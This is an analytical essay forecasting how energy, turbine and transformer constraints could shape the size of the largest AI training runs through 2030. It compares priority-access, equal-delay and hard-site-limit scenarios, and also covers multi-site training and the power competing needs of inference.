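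The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same range. It judges that American power construction, together with efforts to connect data centers in different regions, is likely enough for runs of about 10 GW, so energy will probably not stop compute from growing this decade. A year earlier, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) forecast only 1 to 5 GW for the largest runs in 2030 but reached much the same conclusion about energy. The forecast roughly tripled while the conclusion barely changed, which suggests that the conclusion rests more on general confidence in supply than on a count of equipment.

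Construction has since outpaced the forecast. At EPRI's growth rates, the largest training run would have drawn 400 to 640 MW in November 2026. New Carlisle could already draw about 1,240 MW, including cooling, although nobody outside the companies knows how much of that power a single run uses.

That lead should shrink. The power draw of the largest single site has grown 2.3-fold a year, near the bottom of EPRI's range. Microsoft's Fairwater site, the largest now planned, implies growth of only about 1.7-fold a year through mid-2028, when it would draw about 2.7 GW with cooling, compared with 1.4 to 3.4 GW on the forecast path. At the slower rate, the largest site would still pass 4 GW before 2030 but would probably not get near 16 GW.

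### What a year's delay costs

Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a 3.3-fold increase each year. If every leading campus opened 12 months late, the record on any given date would be lower by a factor of 3.3. That factor is uncertain, and ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 when Epoch varied the data within their margins of error.

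The loss is smaller if only the power is late. Annual growth of 3.3 times in computing comes from roughly 2.3 times more power and 1.4 times more computing per megawatt. A developer that learns of a one-year delay early enough to buy later, better chips loses only a factor of 2.3, instead of the 3.3 it would lose if its chips had already been delivered.

A delay at one campus may hardly affect the record. In Epoch's June projections, a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, reaches 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, six weeks before Hyperion reaches 3.7 million. If Hyperion opened a year late, the record in early 2028 would be only 5 percent lower. The drop in Meta's own largest campus would be far greater, since its next-largest, Prometheus, is much smaller than Hyperion. Epoch had expected Prometheus to reach 1 million by October 2026, but in late November it was not among the five largest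 sites, presumably because Epoch had revised its estimate.

After a one-time delay of 12 months, the largest training run stays a factor of 3.3 below the old path for as long as growth continues at the old rate. If growth slows instead, the gap starts small and keeps widening. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect slower growth. It estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, because larger projects need new data centers, then new power plants, and eventually new chip factories. Investors also want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next.

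At 3.3 times a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.9 years. If it took a year longer, growth would fall to about 2.2 times a year:

| Years after the change | How far below the old path: one slip of 12 months | How far below the old path: growth slows to 2.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 3 | 3.3 times | 3.4 times |
| 4 | 3.3 times | 5.1 times |

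Epoch applied this argument mainly to a company's total computing. In 2025, it thought training runs could keep growing fast for another one to two years if companies gave them a larger share of that computing, and that time is now running out. Epoch also allowed only two to three years for a very large power plant, which is too short for one that still needs heavy-duty turbines.

Turbine shortages could cause a one-time delay or a lasting slowdown in the growth of AI developers' power supply. A five-year wait is a one-time delay for companies that can plan five years ahead, because they can order turbines for 2032 now and for 2033 next year. But GE Vernova plans to raise its output from 20 GW a year to 30 GW by 2030, growth of about 11 percent a year. An industry trying to double its power every year or so can't do that for long with new turbines. The largest campus can keep doubling for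 longer by taking a growing share of them.

### Three scenarios for the end of 2030

The scenarios below differ only in how much power the largest campus has. All of them assume 4,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. That is a little over three times the efficiency of Colossus 2 and Abilene, and matches four years of improvement at EPRI's lower rate of 33 percent. Facility power is 1.2 times IT power. Every run lasts 100 days at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, so each gigawatt of IT power supports:

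> 4 million × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.4 × 10^28 operations

In the **priority access** scenario, the leading developer gets equipment as soon as it can use it, and other buyers wait. The capacity of its largest campus starts from Fairwater's planned 2.26 GW in mid-2028 and keeps doubling every 16 months, the pace that today's plans imply. Two doublings bring it to about 9.0 GW by the end of 2030 (2.26 × 2 × 2).

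In the **equal delay** scenario, manufacturers fill orders in sequence and all large campuses run 12 months late. Power grows 1.68 times a year, so the delay reduces the largest campus from 9.0 GW to 9.0 ÷ 1.68 ≈ 5.4 GW. Its owner knows about the delay early enough to buy the newest chips.

Under a **hard site limit**, transmission lines, pipelines or local consent prevent any campus from exceeding today's largest plan, whatever its owner pays. That plan is for 2.26 GW, with new chips in 2030.

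| Scenario | IT power | Facility power | H100-equivalents | Compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority access | 9.0 GW | 10.9 GW | 36 million | 1.3 × 10^29 |
| Equal delay | 5.4 GW | 6.5 GW | 22 million | 7 × 10^28 |
| Hard site limit | 2.3 GW | 2.7 GW | 9 million | 3 × 10^28 |

The highest result is about four times the lowest, roughly the growth in training compute in a typical year since 2018. Even under the hard limit, the largest run would use about 60 times as much compute as Grok 4, but none of the scenarios keeps up with the historical trend. EPRI puts Grok 3, released in February 2025, at 4 × 10^26 operations. If compute grew 4.2 times a year from there, it would reach almost 2 × 10^30 operations by the end of 2030, about 15 times the priority case. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic and training for 200 days would each double the compute of the priority case, but even with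 both changes it would be less than a third of the trend.

The priority case is probably close to the most one site could manage. If the campus made all its own electricity, it would need 14 to 19 GW of turbines, a quarter to more than a third of what the leading manufacturers can build in a year. Heavy-duty turbines ordered now would arrive too late, so the developer would have to use existing reservations, smaller machines or the grid. The grid would struggle too, since the highest-capacity lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

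At Nvidia's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost about $545 billion, more than the largest technology companies together spent on all capital projects in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at five hyperscalers was about to exceed the cash their businesses bring in. A later Epoch analysis of Anthropic still found financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Both findings could be right for 2026 and 2027, but neither suggests that raising half a trillion dollars for one site would be easy.

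A government could get closer to the priority case than a company could. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a national project that uses the Defense Production Act to requisition power from nearby plants. Expanding the planned campus at Abilene to 7.4 GW would take about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity, and expanding the one at Homer City, Pennsylvania, to the same size would take about 6 percent of that state's. Requisitioned power needs no new turbines, but the project would still need new lines and substations, and other customers would have less power.

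The strict version of the hard limit also looks unlikely. The air permit for Amazon's GW Ranch site already covers 5 GW of delivered power, and Crusoe says it designed a campus in Wyoming to grow to 10 GW. If either company builds two-thirds of that capacity by 2030, the limit would not hold. The limit would also restrict compute less than power. Fairwater would have about 5 million H100-equivalents with chips as efficient as Hyperion's, and replacing those with 2030 chips would raise the total to 9 million on the same grid connection.

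A developer at the limit could also train for longer. A 400-day run at 2.26 GW uses as much compute as a 100-day run at 9 GW. EPRI cites research that puts the longest sensible run at 14 to 15 months, because a competitor that starts later with better chips and algorithms would finish a better model by the same date. A 400-day run is just short enough, but the developer would get its model ten months later than a rival with the larger campus. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumed that runs would last no more than nine months.

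### Training one model at several sites

A limit on one campus matters less if a developer can train one model across several. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster. In May 2025, Nvidia tested the method on two data centers 1,000 km apart, using a model with 340 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns).

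The simplest method is data parallelism. Every site holds a full copy of the model and uses its own part of each batch of training data to calculate how the parameters should change. The sites then exchange and combine those changes so that every copy stays identical. They do this after each batch, so they need very fast links.

Epoch AI worked out what it would take to spread a 10 GW training run across 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States. Each site would be beside an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of fiber-optic cable would connect them.

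The model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). With 1.1 billion tokens in a batch, it needs about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the sites have to process each batch in about 4.8 seconds. Epoch wanted the exchange to add no more than 5 percent to that, or about a quarter of a second:

| Part of the exchange | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
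| Signal travels around the ring | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km | 24 milliseconds |
| Sites send the changes | 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second | About 190 milliseconds |
| Total | | About 220 milliseconds |

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Laying the fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million. This $410 million total would add less than half a percent to the cost of construction, since the data centers would cost about $90 billion to build and the servers another $150 billion. The run would take at most five days longer than it would at a single site.

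Epoch's run reaches 5 × 10^28 operations, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, assuming 2025 hardware, 8-bit arithmetic and 30 percent utilization. A real run would probably be easier than this test, because developers now spend much of their training compute on having models generate practice data and attempt problems, which requires much less communication between sites.

The network would still be harder to run than one campus. Every link adds a point of failure, and a developer would need permits for data centers in many states and for the cable between them. A new training method that needs more communication could also make the network obsolete, while a single campus can run any method. Epoch therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to link them only when they run out of better options, which fits what they are doing now.

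Using existing plants would reduce the need for new turbines, but not for transformers. One 10 GW site needs 34 transformers of 300 MW, without spares. Epoch's 23 sites would need 48, or 41 percent more, because the number is rounded up at each site, although a manufacturer could reduce that by making units to fit each one. Smaller sites have other advantages with utilities. Requests for more than 200 MW wait over 55 months for a grid connection, and a utility can replace a lost 400 MW customer more easily than a 5 GW one. Epoch also cites an estimate that the grid's existing spare capacity could supply 76 GW of new data centers if those centers reduced their power use for 22 hours a year.

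Part of the study is already out of date. In October 2025, Epoch knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power, but Colossus 2 exceeded that within a year. Large single sites have been somewhat easier to power than Epoch assumed, so developers may not need to link sites until later.

Once developers can train across several sites, the limit on a run will be the capacity a developer can get across its whole fleet. Four sites of 2.26 GW together have the same 9 GW as the single campus in the priority case. If communication between them adds 5 percent to the time, they would finish the same run in 105 days. A hard limit on each site would then delay the run by five days and add some engineering difficulty, if the developer can equip all four.

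This works for companies that own or rent large campuses with dedicated cables. Volunteers who pool computers over the internet have much slower connections, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds them unlikely to gather enough computing power to match leading developers this decade.

### Customers and experiments need power too

Besides large training runs, AI companies use power for inference (answering customers' requests) and for the many small experiments that precede those runs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each took roughly a third of AI power.

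Suppose a developer plans a 12 GW fleet, with a 5 GW campus for training and 7 GW at smaller sites for customers and experiments. The campus gets all the turbines and transformers it needs and opens on time, but equipment shortages delay some of the smaller sites, leaving the fleet with only 9 GW. If the developer still uses 5 GW for training, it has 4 GW for everything else, whereas giving customers and experiments their full 7 GW leaves only 2 GW for training. Cutting both in proportion leaves 3.75 GW for the training run, a quarter less than planned.

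A shortage also increases the revenue a developer gives up by using a campus for training. Training for 100 days on a 5 GW campus means giving up about $16 billion at $12 billion per gigawatt-year, or about $63 billion at the price Google pays SpaceX. Developers with large cash reserves might accept that to stay ahead, but one that depends on revenue to pay its landlord might not.

EPRI projects that American AI capacity will be between 30 and 70 GW in 2030. If a third goes to training and five developers share it equally, each would have 2 GW in the low case and 4.7 GW in the high case. A 10.9 GW run would take more than the entire training share in the low case and almost half of it in the high case. So the priority scenario requires either a fast national buildout or one developer far ahead of the others.

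A survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to the middle of that range. The median forecast was that AI would use 7.4 percent of American electricity by the end of 2030. At today's consumption, that is an average of 37 GW. Data centers' average draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, so they would need 46 to 62 GW of capacity.

Developers can still take computing from other users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Much of the rest goes to uses such as advertising and to smaller cloud customers, who may pay less. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about four times a year, while the computing power of all new AI chips grows about 2.5 times, by Epoch AI's count. Anthropic is evidently gaining share, which can offset a slow national buildout for a few years.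 Google and Meta can do this more easily, because each owns a huge fleet of chips and, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, gives only part of it to its frontier AI lab.

More efficient inference would also free some power for training. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing now does more of that work. But in May 2026 it found that customers' demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. If that continues, the freed power will go to serving customers, leaving little extra for training.

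Training has one advantage in this competition because it doesn't need the power all year. After a 100-day run, the campus's owner can sell the other 265 days of the year. A developer can also make room for the run by postponing experiments or limiting free users for three months. Neither is easy when paying customers already want more than the fleet can deliver, and the developer has to repeat the cutbacks for the next model.
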